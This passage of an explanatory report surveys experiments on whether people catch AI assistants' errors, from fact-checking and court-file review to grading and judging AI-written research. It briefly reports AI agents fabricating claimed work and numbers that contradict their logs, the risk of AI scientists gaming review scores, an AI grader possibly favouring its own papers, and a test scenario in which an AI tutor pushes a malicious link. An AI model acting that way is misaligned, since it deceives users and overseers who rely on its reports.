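The best display also depends on how accurate the assistant is. Compared with evidence alone, the full output without confidence raised raters' accuracy by nearly 7 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 where the AI was wrong. If those effects held on other items, the full output would give higher average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues did find that some other displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. A developer who chose a display by its average score on all items could easily pick one that misleads raters on the hardest items.

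None of the nine forms saved time. All of them slowed raters down compared with working alone, and raw search results took the longest.

### Practice and pay

The benefit of evidence faded as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score now lowered accuracy to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004). The assistant was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so following it could correct fewer of the better raters' mistakes and overturn more of their right answers. Practice probably caused the improvement, but the researchers did not assign anyone to practise, and stronger raters may have been more likely to return.

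Jain and colleagues recommend using the AI's verdict where the AI is confident and a majority vote of people elsewhere. Across all 1,918 sentences, this combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the researchers collected the evidence-assisted votes later, from a pool that included people who had already practised. When they tested both kinds of rater in the same later round, the combination was right 90.5% of the time with evidence and 90.3% without. It was still more accurate than the AI alone, but practice may account for most of the original two-point difference between raters with and without evidence.

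Paying for accuracy did not prevent overreliance. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1% (*p* = 0.049). But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than those who worked alone (*p* < 0.001).

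### Two suggestions, or smaller questions

A rater who sees two answers at least knows that the AI has an alternative. When Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers to 122 difficult questions from several fields, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right, but did not rise significantly where it was wrong.

They call this overreliance because 61% of people's answers followed one of the suggestions even when the model's own answer was wrong. But accuracy on those questions did not fall below the unaided level of 19.3%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −2.2 to +12.7 points. The average therefore shows no sign of overreliance in the sense of people giving up answers they would have got right.

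Some individual questions do show overreliance. In a larger set of 191 questions, the researchers found 15 on which both suggestions were wrong and most people were right unaided but wrong with the suggestions. On 18 others, most people were right even though both suggestions were wrong. The difference seemed to depend on how hard the suggestion was to check. Eight of the 15 failures were web-search questions, which take patience to answer, and a ready-made answer let people skip that work. People could quickly check a suggestion that was nearly right or that pointed to one passage in a long text.

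Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into subtasks. The model, GPT-5-mini, wrote about nine subtasks per question, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to supply answers where its confidence was below 0.8, which was about one subtask in five. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

| Condition | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
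|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Subtasks produced a smaller imbalance, but mainly because they helped in neither case. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people not seeing the model's answers, yet they describe an interface in which each subtask displayed the model's proposed answer. Because the model wrote the final answer, these figures measure the whole procedure more than they measure people's judgment.

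The results varied widely by type of question. On web-search questions that required several facts, the majority answer was right 55% of the time with subtasks and 45% without. On graduate-level science questions, it was right 8.3% of the time with subtasks and 50% without. On the small set of questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, it was never right. In one of these, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people working on them could not correct a wrong answer to that question.

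### An assistant that cites court files

The clearest counterexample comes from law. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule against them by default, but it must first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with judges and staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles to build an assistant for this check. For each requirement, it gives a recommendation, an explanation and quotations or tables from the case file. Software confirms that each quotation appears in the file before the model writes its explanation, and the reviewer can open the highlighted page.

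The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, then up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Each case file ran to about 55 pages. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and spent 25.9% less time on it. They rejected most of the wrong recommendations but sometimes accepted ones that unaided students would have caught. The gains from correct advice were larger than these losses.

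Like the full output that misled raters in the study by Jain and colleagues, this assistant gave a verdict, reasoning and evidence together. Its accuracy probably explains much of the difference in results. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant was right 92.7% of the time and unaided students 88.4%, whereas Jain and colleagues had chosen sentences on which their fact-checker was worse than people. The task also made the assistant's answers easy to check. The biggest gains were on requirements such as the date of the last payment, which takes a long time to find in the file but seconds to confirm. Students with the assistant averaged 93.7%, one point better than the assistant alone, though the researchers did not show that this advantage was statistically significant.

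Average accuracy is a poor measure of error-catching here because only 89 of the 1,428 requirements that each group reviewed had a defect. Someone who approved everything would have scored about 93.8%. Students with the assistant caught about 75 of the 89 defects, compared with 67 for unaided students, and wrongly rejected about half as many sound requirements. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Most of the extra catches involved one requirement, that the creditor ask for no more than the original complaint did.

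### Making people think first

A developer can change when people see the assistant's output rather than what it contains. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed the idea of "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. Some people saw these at once, while others had to either make their own choice first, click a button to see them, or wait 30 seconds.

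The three forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better alone. People also found the most effective designs harder to use, and liked and trusted them less. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the designs may do little for the raters who need them most.

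People who commit to an answer first can still be talked out of it when the assistant can argue back. In the conversation experiments by Jones and colleagues, many people gave up correct answers they had already recorded. Recording first answers is still useful because it lets a developer measure how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. But Bansal and colleagues note that making people solve a problem before seeing the AI's answer may remove the speed that made the AI attractive.

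Asking people questions about the AI's approach may be a safeguard that takes less effort. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would change if a key step were different, and some about both. A control group answered neither kind of question.

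Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental effort. Combining them with what-if questions did not appear to help further and may have been counterproductive. Participants, however, thought the what-if questions were more helpful. In both experiments, people preferred less protective designs, so a developer who chose a safeguard by asking raters which they liked could easily choose the wrong one.

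## Do independent checking and expertise correct the mistake?

In experiments so far, neither looking up an AI system's answers nor knowing the subject has reliably stopped people from accepting wrong answers. People who spent about 20 minutes researching each of a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Nursing students and experienced teachers also let AI errors through. Checking has worked best where people could quickly find a passage that settled the question.

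### People who outscored their chatbot

The most hopeful evidence comes from the first sandwiching experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues gave people an error-prone Anthropic chatbot and two kinds of four-option questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of practice exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology. The others were about long stories that people had only five minutes to search. Four people worked on each kind, answering 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it.

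| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the chatbot, votes pooled by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best method tried, the chatbot reasoned through each question 20 times and then answered from the reasoning that another model rated highest. People working with the chatbot still did about 10 points better.

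They also described sensible ways of questioning the chatbot. On exam questions, they asked for definitions and specific facts before asking for help with the question itself, so that a false answer would not influence them early on. Some tested each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, because the chatbot tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes.

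The sample was small, and the researchers dropped a fifth person from each group who had scored far higher than the others without help (84% on exam questions and 89% on stories). They did this because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but dropping the best performers makes it harder to see when assistance fails. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which raters of open questions can't do. They don't seem to have learned much from this feedback, since their assisted accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the work to the second.

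Confidence rose along with accuracy, from 54% to 80% on exam questions and from 38% to 75% on stories. But the pooled vote was right on only 81% of the 84 exam questions where it reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

One participant had to identify which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked the chatbot about laissez-faire and authoritarian leadership separately, and it rejected both. The participant then chose democratic leadership, but the correct answer was authoritarian. The chatbot had also contradicted itself, first calling laissez-faire leadership the least productive style and then saying the same of authoritarian leadership. The participant either missed the contradiction or noticed it and still trusted the point on which both replies agreed.

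### Knowing some answers and borrowing the rest

Recchia and colleagues later checked the transcripts to see whether questioning the chatbot explained the gains. On exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly (*p* = 0.013). They were most accurate when they sent none. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model produced the same pattern.

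The researchers suggest that people partly used a much simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to those they didn't. In a rough calculation, people who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest from four options will be right 57.2% of the time, which matches the unaided score. If they accept the chatbot's answers instead of guessing, and it is right on 57.2% of those questions too, they will score 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that people in the experiment scored with its help.

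The close match is partly luck, because the chatbot probably did worse on questions that people found difficult, and people often half know an answer. The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, since a hard question could cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. But the calculation shows that people could have gained this much without catching any errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

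This strategy helps less as models improve. The person accepts all of the model's mistakes on questions they don't know, so their advantage over the model equals the share of questions they do know multiplied by how often the model gets those questions wrong. In the calculation above, this is 43% of 42.8%, or about 18 percentage points. If the model got 95% of those questions right, the advantage would shrink to about 2 points.

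The same explanation does not fit the story questions, because people did not start out knowing what happens in the obscure science-fiction stories and so had few answers of their own to keep. Recchia and colleagues found no significant link between conversation length and accuracy on these questions, in either the original experiment or the repeat.

A better explanation is that people could check the chatbot's answers. Participants asked it for a quotation containing the answer, then searched the story for that quotation. Even a paraphrase often included a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that led them to the right passage. They found the chatbot less useful on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details or rely on weak hints. The story results are therefore decent evidence that non-experts can supervise a model, at least when a keyword search can find the text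 that settles the question.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

A single text rarely settles a specialist question. In their preliminary experiment on such questions, Recchia and colleagues gave participants no outside sources, and participants spent only a few minutes on each question. In the main experiment, the researchers gave participants web access and much more time.

The participants were 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Experts had written or adapted the questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time,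 but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and revised their probabilities again. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

About half of the participants also received guidance from GPT-4, which listed six questions to research, each marked as high, medium or low priority. In an example from Recchia and colleagues, two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku* and explained that *krixa* means "scream". Its two high-priority suggestions were to look up each of these words, which someone with a dictionary could do in a minute or two. A lower-priority suggestion was to look for idioms that might affect the translation, which would be much harder for someone who had never studied the language.

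The guidance did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74% (*p* = 0.19). The two groups also did not differ significantly in the probabilities they gave to the correct answers. If the groups were about equal in size, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy of roughly −3 to +1 percentage points. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit on these questions. However, there were only 48 questions, and the model got only 12 of them wrong, so they can't represent every subject.

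The researchers ran the experiment in two waves. Among the 67 people in the first wave, the guidance seems to have reduced accuracy from 74% to 72% (*p* = 0.027). Among the 39 people in the second, accuracy was 75% with guidance and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second wave had revised instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer, on top of the $17.50 per question that everyone received. Either change could have made people use the guidance more carefully. But the researchers had not planned to analyse the waves separately, and the second was small.

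Neither group beat the deference baseline of 75%, the accuracy they would have had by accepting every GPT-4 answer. At 20 minutes per question, their research took about 1,700 hours in total.

Participants ended up far more accurate than they began. Before seeing GPT-4's answer, the average participant gave the correct answer close to even odds, and by the end those odds had roughly tripled. The main comparison can't separate the effect of participants' research from that of GPT-4's advice, because everyone in both groups did the research and saw the advice.

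### When finding nothing wrong counts as confirmation

People's confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose when they read them and rose again after they tried to verify them, so research was not a useful safeguard.

Participants could partly tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. From start to finish, the odds they gave its answer grew about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. But they didn't recognise wrong answers well enough to change their minds often enough. Guidance didn't help them tell the difference. People who received it moved less toward GPT-4's right answers and just as far toward its wrong ones, so it made them a little more sceptical only when GPT-4 was right, which reduced their accuracy.

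Judging by their explanations, many participants went wrong by treating a failure to find a contradiction as evidence that GPT-4 was right. One person researched a medical condition, found nothing that specifically disputed the answer, and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another, deciding whether a court would admit hearsay (a statement made outside court), found several exceptions that seemed to allow it and nothing in favour of the other option. GPT-4 was wrong in both cases.

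Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one if the answer were wrong. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and research never seems to contradict a right answer. If a searcher would expose 80% of wrong answers, finding no contradiction should raise confidence from 75% to about 94%. If the searcher would expose only 20% of them, confidence should rise only to about 79%. People who know little about evidence law can't easily tell how many wrong answers their own searches would expose.

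Recchia and colleagues asked experts to assess the search guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. The experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions, and 55% of those marked high priority, were likely to steer a non-expert toward the correct answer. Each set of six contained at least one useful suggestion, but a participant who gave them all equal time would have spent just over three minutes on each, and many suggestions needed much longer.

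One participant reasoned that GPT-4's conclusion might be wrong if the answer to any of the suggested questions disagreed with it. All the answers agreed, so the participant accepted the conclusion. This test is weak because the same model wrote both the conclusion and the questions for checking it. If the conclusion overlooks the decisive legal rule, the questions may well omit it too.

Recchia and colleagues describe two biases that could be involved. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, whatever the source of the belief, and to discount information that doesn't. Someone who accepts GPT-4's answer because a computer produced it shows automation bias. If they then read ten web pages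 and remember mainly the parts that fit the answer, they show confirmation bias.

The researchers attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Participants had good reason to favour GPT-4's answer, since it was usually right, and even an impartial search can turn up misleading evidence on a difficult subject. A better test would have some people do their research before seeing the model's answer. If they were then more likely to reject wrong answers, seeing the answer first would be part of the problem. If not, it would be more likely that they couldn't understand what they found.

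If bias is the main cause, a developer could hide the model's answer until the rater has finished checking. That would fit with the finding that selected evidence alone helped raters catch an AI fact-checker's errors more than the same kind of evidence with a verdict attached. But Recchia and colleagues point out that hiding the answer may not be enough, because raters can often guess what the model would say. For instance, someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its intentions already knows what it claims. If lack of knowledge is the main cause, the obvious remedy is to hire more knowledgeable raters.

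### Does expertise protect people?

A study of nursing suggests that people who can judge a case correctly on their own may still follow bad advice about it, even though experts should know what a mistake looks like and where to find the evidence against it. The researchers published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* and described it for a general audience in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

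A dozen licensed nurses and 450 nursing students reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They reviewed cases without AI, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both. Participants performed well if they showed more concern for patients who had emergencies than for those who did not.

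When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. If the measure is the gap in concern between patients who were in danger and patients who were safe, as the description suggests, a loss of 100% means that the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups, and a greater loss means that people worried more about the safe patients. Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference, so a kind of explanation did not protect people here either.

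Some of this was clearly overreliance. Without the AI, participants easily judged certain cases that it did badly on, but they consistently got those cases wrong after seeing its misleading prediction. Follow-up analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

The percentages describe the best and worst predictions, not the average effect of using the system, and ten cases are too few to estimate how often such errors would occur on a ward. Nearly all the participants were students. They knew far more about patients than the freelancers knew about surgery, but the dozen licensed nurses were too few to show whether years of practice would have helped.

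In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) describe a larger experiment in Greece with 1,339 schoolteachers, who had about 20 years' experience on average. Each teacher saw a student's answers to five questions and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made 5 too harsh, and others saw one, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggested grade came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked them what grade the work deserved.

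The table shows how far the teachers' grades were from the fair grade, on average. A teacher who accepted the suggestion unchanged would be 3 points off. The last column adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their age, subject and county.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to AI | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off | +0.30 (*p* = 0.003) |
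| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off | −0.11 (*p* = 0.69) |

Teachers left more of a harsh error uncorrected when they thought an AI had made it. The paper and press coverage emphasise the adjusted difference, which is 22% of the average error under the colleague label. The unadjusted difference is 14%, and even the adjusted difference of 0.30 points is modest on a ten-point scale. The larger failure was that teachers' grades were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average under both labels, although they had all the information they needed. Most of the problem therefore seems to have been the influence of any suggested grade, with deference to AI adding to it when the grade was harsh.

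For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find a significant difference between the two situations. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence in an AI grader. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the source's ability only after grading the work, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations.

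More expertise did not clearly help. The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with teaching experience. It was significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but not among teachers who were older, had only a first degree or felt less confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents this pattern as one of the study's most striking findings and quotes researcher Rigissa Megalokonomou, who called it "counterintuitive and concerning". The paper interprets it more cautiously because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

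No teacher graded the work without a suggested grade, so the experiment can't measure overreliance itself or the total harm the suggestion did. It also tested teachers' willingness to overrule a grade more than their ability to detect a subtle error. That makes the result harder to dismiss in one respect, because lack of knowledge can't explain why teachers left a visible error partly uncorrected. But they had little at stake beyond a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, and might have taken more care when grading a real student.

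Doctors can make similar mistakes. Digital Health Insights reported on experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI system misclassified how sensitive patients were to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, but doctors still did not recognise that it was useless. The doctors' results closely resembled those of laypeople in an earlier study by the same team. Medical training may not have helped much, since the evidence against the treatment was a comparison of recovery rates.

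In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists made the opposite mistake by giving AI predictions too little weight. This was part of the reason the predictions did not improve their average performance. Patient information that the AI lacked did improve it. Experts who trust their own judgment may therefore gain little from a good assistant, and advising them to be more sceptical of it could make their performance worse.

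The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent evidence. If both are based on the same scan, a misleading feature in the image can fool both the doctor and the AI, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

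## What is different about judging unfamiliar research claims?

Assisted-judge experiments mostly use questions whose answers someone has already checked. Research claims often have no checked answer, and the people rating them may not know the subject well enough to tell a sound argument from a weak one. In recent studies, even experienced researchers rating work without AI help often did only a little better than guessing. Raters like these have few firm judgments of their own to weigh against a mistaken assistant's advice. Unlike quiz takers, though, they may be able to rerun the experiment behind a claim.

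### One claim, five differences

Suppose a junior rater has to score a paper that an AI system wrote. According to the paper, a new training method makes language models less deceptive. The method gives a model further training on 10,000 conversations in which a speaker admits to not knowing something. On a test, the original model answered deceptively 30% of the time and the trained model 12%. (The example is invented.)

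The paper's weak point is its control, the comparison meant to show what would have happened without the method. The control is the original model, which had no further training, but further training on any conversations might have lowered the rate. A better control would be a second copy of the model trained on 10,000 ordinary conversations. If its rate also fell to 12%, the admissions of ignorance would have made no difference. The rater half suspects a problem and asks an AI assistant, which defends the paper by arguing that the two models differ only in the training, so the training must have caused the drop. That is true, but it doesn't show which part of the training mattered.

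A question about a story has one right answer, and the researchers know it. Part of the paper's claim also has a right answer, because training on ordinary conversations either lowers the rate as much as the paper's method does or it doesn't. The broader claim, that the method makes models less deceptive, has no definite answer until people agree on what counts as deception and which models the claim covers. The rater's score also has to reflect how much the result matters, which no experiment can determine.

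Raters of unfamiliar research claims get feedback late, if at all. In a quiz experiment, researchers can reveal the right answer within seconds, and people became warier of a consistently wrong assistant only when researchers revealed it. To check the claim here, somebody would first have to train the second copy of the model. It may take years to learn whether the method works on more capable models. By then the rater may have scored hundreds of other papers, and a developer may have used those scores to train new models.

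The rater also has less relevant background knowledge than it seems. People who read AI debates on little-known science topics could sometimes use a half-remembered fact, such as that Concorde carried passengers. The junior rater knows what a control is but may not know that almost any further training can change how a model behaves on a test. To someone who doesn't know this, the assistant's defence sounds complete. Searching the web might not help much, since freelancers who researched a model's specialist answers online became more confident in the wrong ones.

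The paper's flaw is a missing experiment, so no passage in it settles the matter, and the rater has to think of the experiment before noticing that it is missing. Someone checking a chatbot's answer about a story could search for the right line, and reviewers of debt cases could open the page with the payment date. In this paper, every sentence may be accurate, and software that verifies quotations would confirm everything the assistant quoted.

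Experts might not agree on a research claim, whereas careful readers of the long stories nearly always settled on the official answer. Two safety researchers could both notice a weak control and still score the paper differently, because one considers the flaw fatal while the other thinks a small follow-up experiment could fix it.

### Experts and juniors sorting the same ideas

A developer could hire more experienced raters if expertise made research easy to judge. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) compared more and less experienced raters in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced 120 recent management papers from 19 journals to short pitches containing the research question and theory, but no methods, results or names. Raters sorted the pitches into four quality tiers. An answer counted as right if it matched the tier the researchers had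 given to the journal that published the paper.

The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The junior raters were 174 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Guessing would give 25%.

| Who sorted the pitches | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 36.2% | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Eleven general-purpose AI models | 31.1% | – |
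| Best model trained on past journal placements | 59.2% | – |

Despite their years of editing, individual experts did only 4.5 points better than individual juniors. The junior vote had an advantage because each pitch received about 21 junior ratings and only about three expert ones. But when the researchers drew smaller junior panels to match the expert panels, the two groups' votes were still about equally accurate. Within the panels, neither career stage nor confidence nor familiarity with the topic predicted who was right.

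Experts also agreed very little on the exact tier. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.047, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed more about which ideas were roughly better or worse, with a score of 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

These results are easy to overinterpret because the study measured how well people predict a paper's prestige from its idea, which is only part of what a research rater does. Editors normally see the methods and results before they decide, but the pitches left those out, so nobody could have spotted a missing control. A rater who disagreed with a journal's decision may also have been the better judge.

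The trained models' results show that the pitches held more information than most raters used. Some of that information may have been in the wording. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches to brief statements of the idea, one small trained model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although a larger one's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. A trained model could help an editor sort submissions, but it might still give a high score to a polished paper with a bad control.

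The general-purpose models resemble the assistants a rater would probably have, and most of them rated pitches too generously. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the bottom tier, although a quarter of the pitches belonged there. The models did better with direct comparisons. Three of them picked the pitch from the higher tier in 74% to 79% of pairs, so asking an assistant which of two ideas is stronger may be safer than asking whether one idea is good.

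### Comparing two finished reports

People often disagree about finished research too. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had an AI system run small experiments on ideas about language models and write up the results. They recruited 50 people online, all with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

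An agreement rate close to chance can still reflect a clear majority preference. If four raters prefer one report and the fifth prefers the other, only six of the ten pairs of raters agree, so a 4–1 split on every pair of reports would give an agreement rate of just 60%.

A simple model turns agreement into accuracy. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability *p*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

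*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

An agreement rate of 58% then corresponds to *p* = 0.70, so raters could be right 70% of the time and still disagree on 42% of pairs. But they could also be much less accurate if they share a preference for something irrelevant, such as confident writing, because agreeing on a wrong answer raises the agreement rate as much as agreeing on a right one. Ten pairs of reports are also too few to estimate the agreement rate precisely.

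An AI judge agreed with individual raters 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows expert opinion more closely than a typical expert does. That is useful if the goal is to match expert opinion, but the comparison had no independent check on which reports were sound. The 95% confidence interval, 54% to 80%, is also too wide to establish that the AI agreed with people more than they agreed with each other.

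### Choosing between safety proposals

The closest study to the example about deception is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The test has to use human agreement in place of a correct answer because nobody can look up which proposal was better.

The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

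| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, possibly because two people who talk a proposal over move closer to each other's view but not to anyone else's. It may have helped where researchers felt strongly confident, since agreement in those cases rose from 59% to 68%. But those cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion, and the rise is small enough to be due to chance.

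For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen preference an estimated 77% of the time. Because these were clear cases, 53% is a better guide to agreement on an ordinary pair of proposals read alone. Under the simple model above, that would mean each researcher was right about 62% of the time.

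AI models did worse on the 92 clear cases. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Someone guessing on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests because the same proposals appear in several pairs. None of the other models, including newer ones such as Opus 5 and Kimi K3, could be distinguished from guessing.

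Some of the errors had an identifiable cause. The models often dwelt on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Reversing the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, which a rater could detect by asking for a judgment in each order.

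The recorded discussions suggest where an assistant could help. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 9%, one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. An accurate assistant could resolve most of these disagreements by pointing to a sentence or a paper, which the rater could read. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views about what makes a proposal valuable. An assistant can argue for one side of such a dispute, but the rater has little to check the argument against.

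### When good-looking research is unsound

AI systems that write whole papers can improve the presentation faster than the research, so unsound work is less likely to look worse to a rater than sound work.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, looks for a way to beat the paper's results, and writes a new paper. An automated reviewer gave the system's papers a score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from earlier systems. But the researchers found important failings when they examined the papers and submitted them to a conference for AI-written research. They warn that such systems could learn to raise review scores without doing better research, and that invented descriptions of experiments are hard to detect. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the higher-rated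 papers contained more fabrication than the others.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, checked systematically for fabrication. Ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents were given those conditions and attempted every project, each producing a paper, code and logs.

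None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the check for integrity. The most common problems were

- claims of work that the agent had never done
- mismatches between the paper, its code and the agreed procedure
- numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence

All three are hard to detect from the paper alone. A rater usually has to compare the paper with the code or logs to find them, and an assistant given only the paper could defend it without being deceptive.

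A paper failed the integrity check if it failed any single item. The grader was an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, using criteria that the scientists had reviewed and edited. It had also written 15 of the papers, and these did best, with 11 passing the integrity check. Only two other agents had any papers that passed. Favouritism could account for some of GPT-6 Astra's lead, so the overall failure rate is more informative than the ranking.

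Ideas can also look better before anyone tries them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by either experts or an AI model. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects. Ratings of the AI model's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ones, which eliminated the AI ideas' earlier lead. The second set of ratings is still opinion, but it is based on results that someone rating only a proposal cannot see.

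AI assistants may favor AI-assisted work. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page research proposals from student teams, about half of which had worked with AI. Human reviewers rated the two groups almost equally, but GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to the proposals written with AI. The gap in GPT-4.1's scores was largest for "broad applicability", which is easy to claim but hard to check in a one-page proposal.

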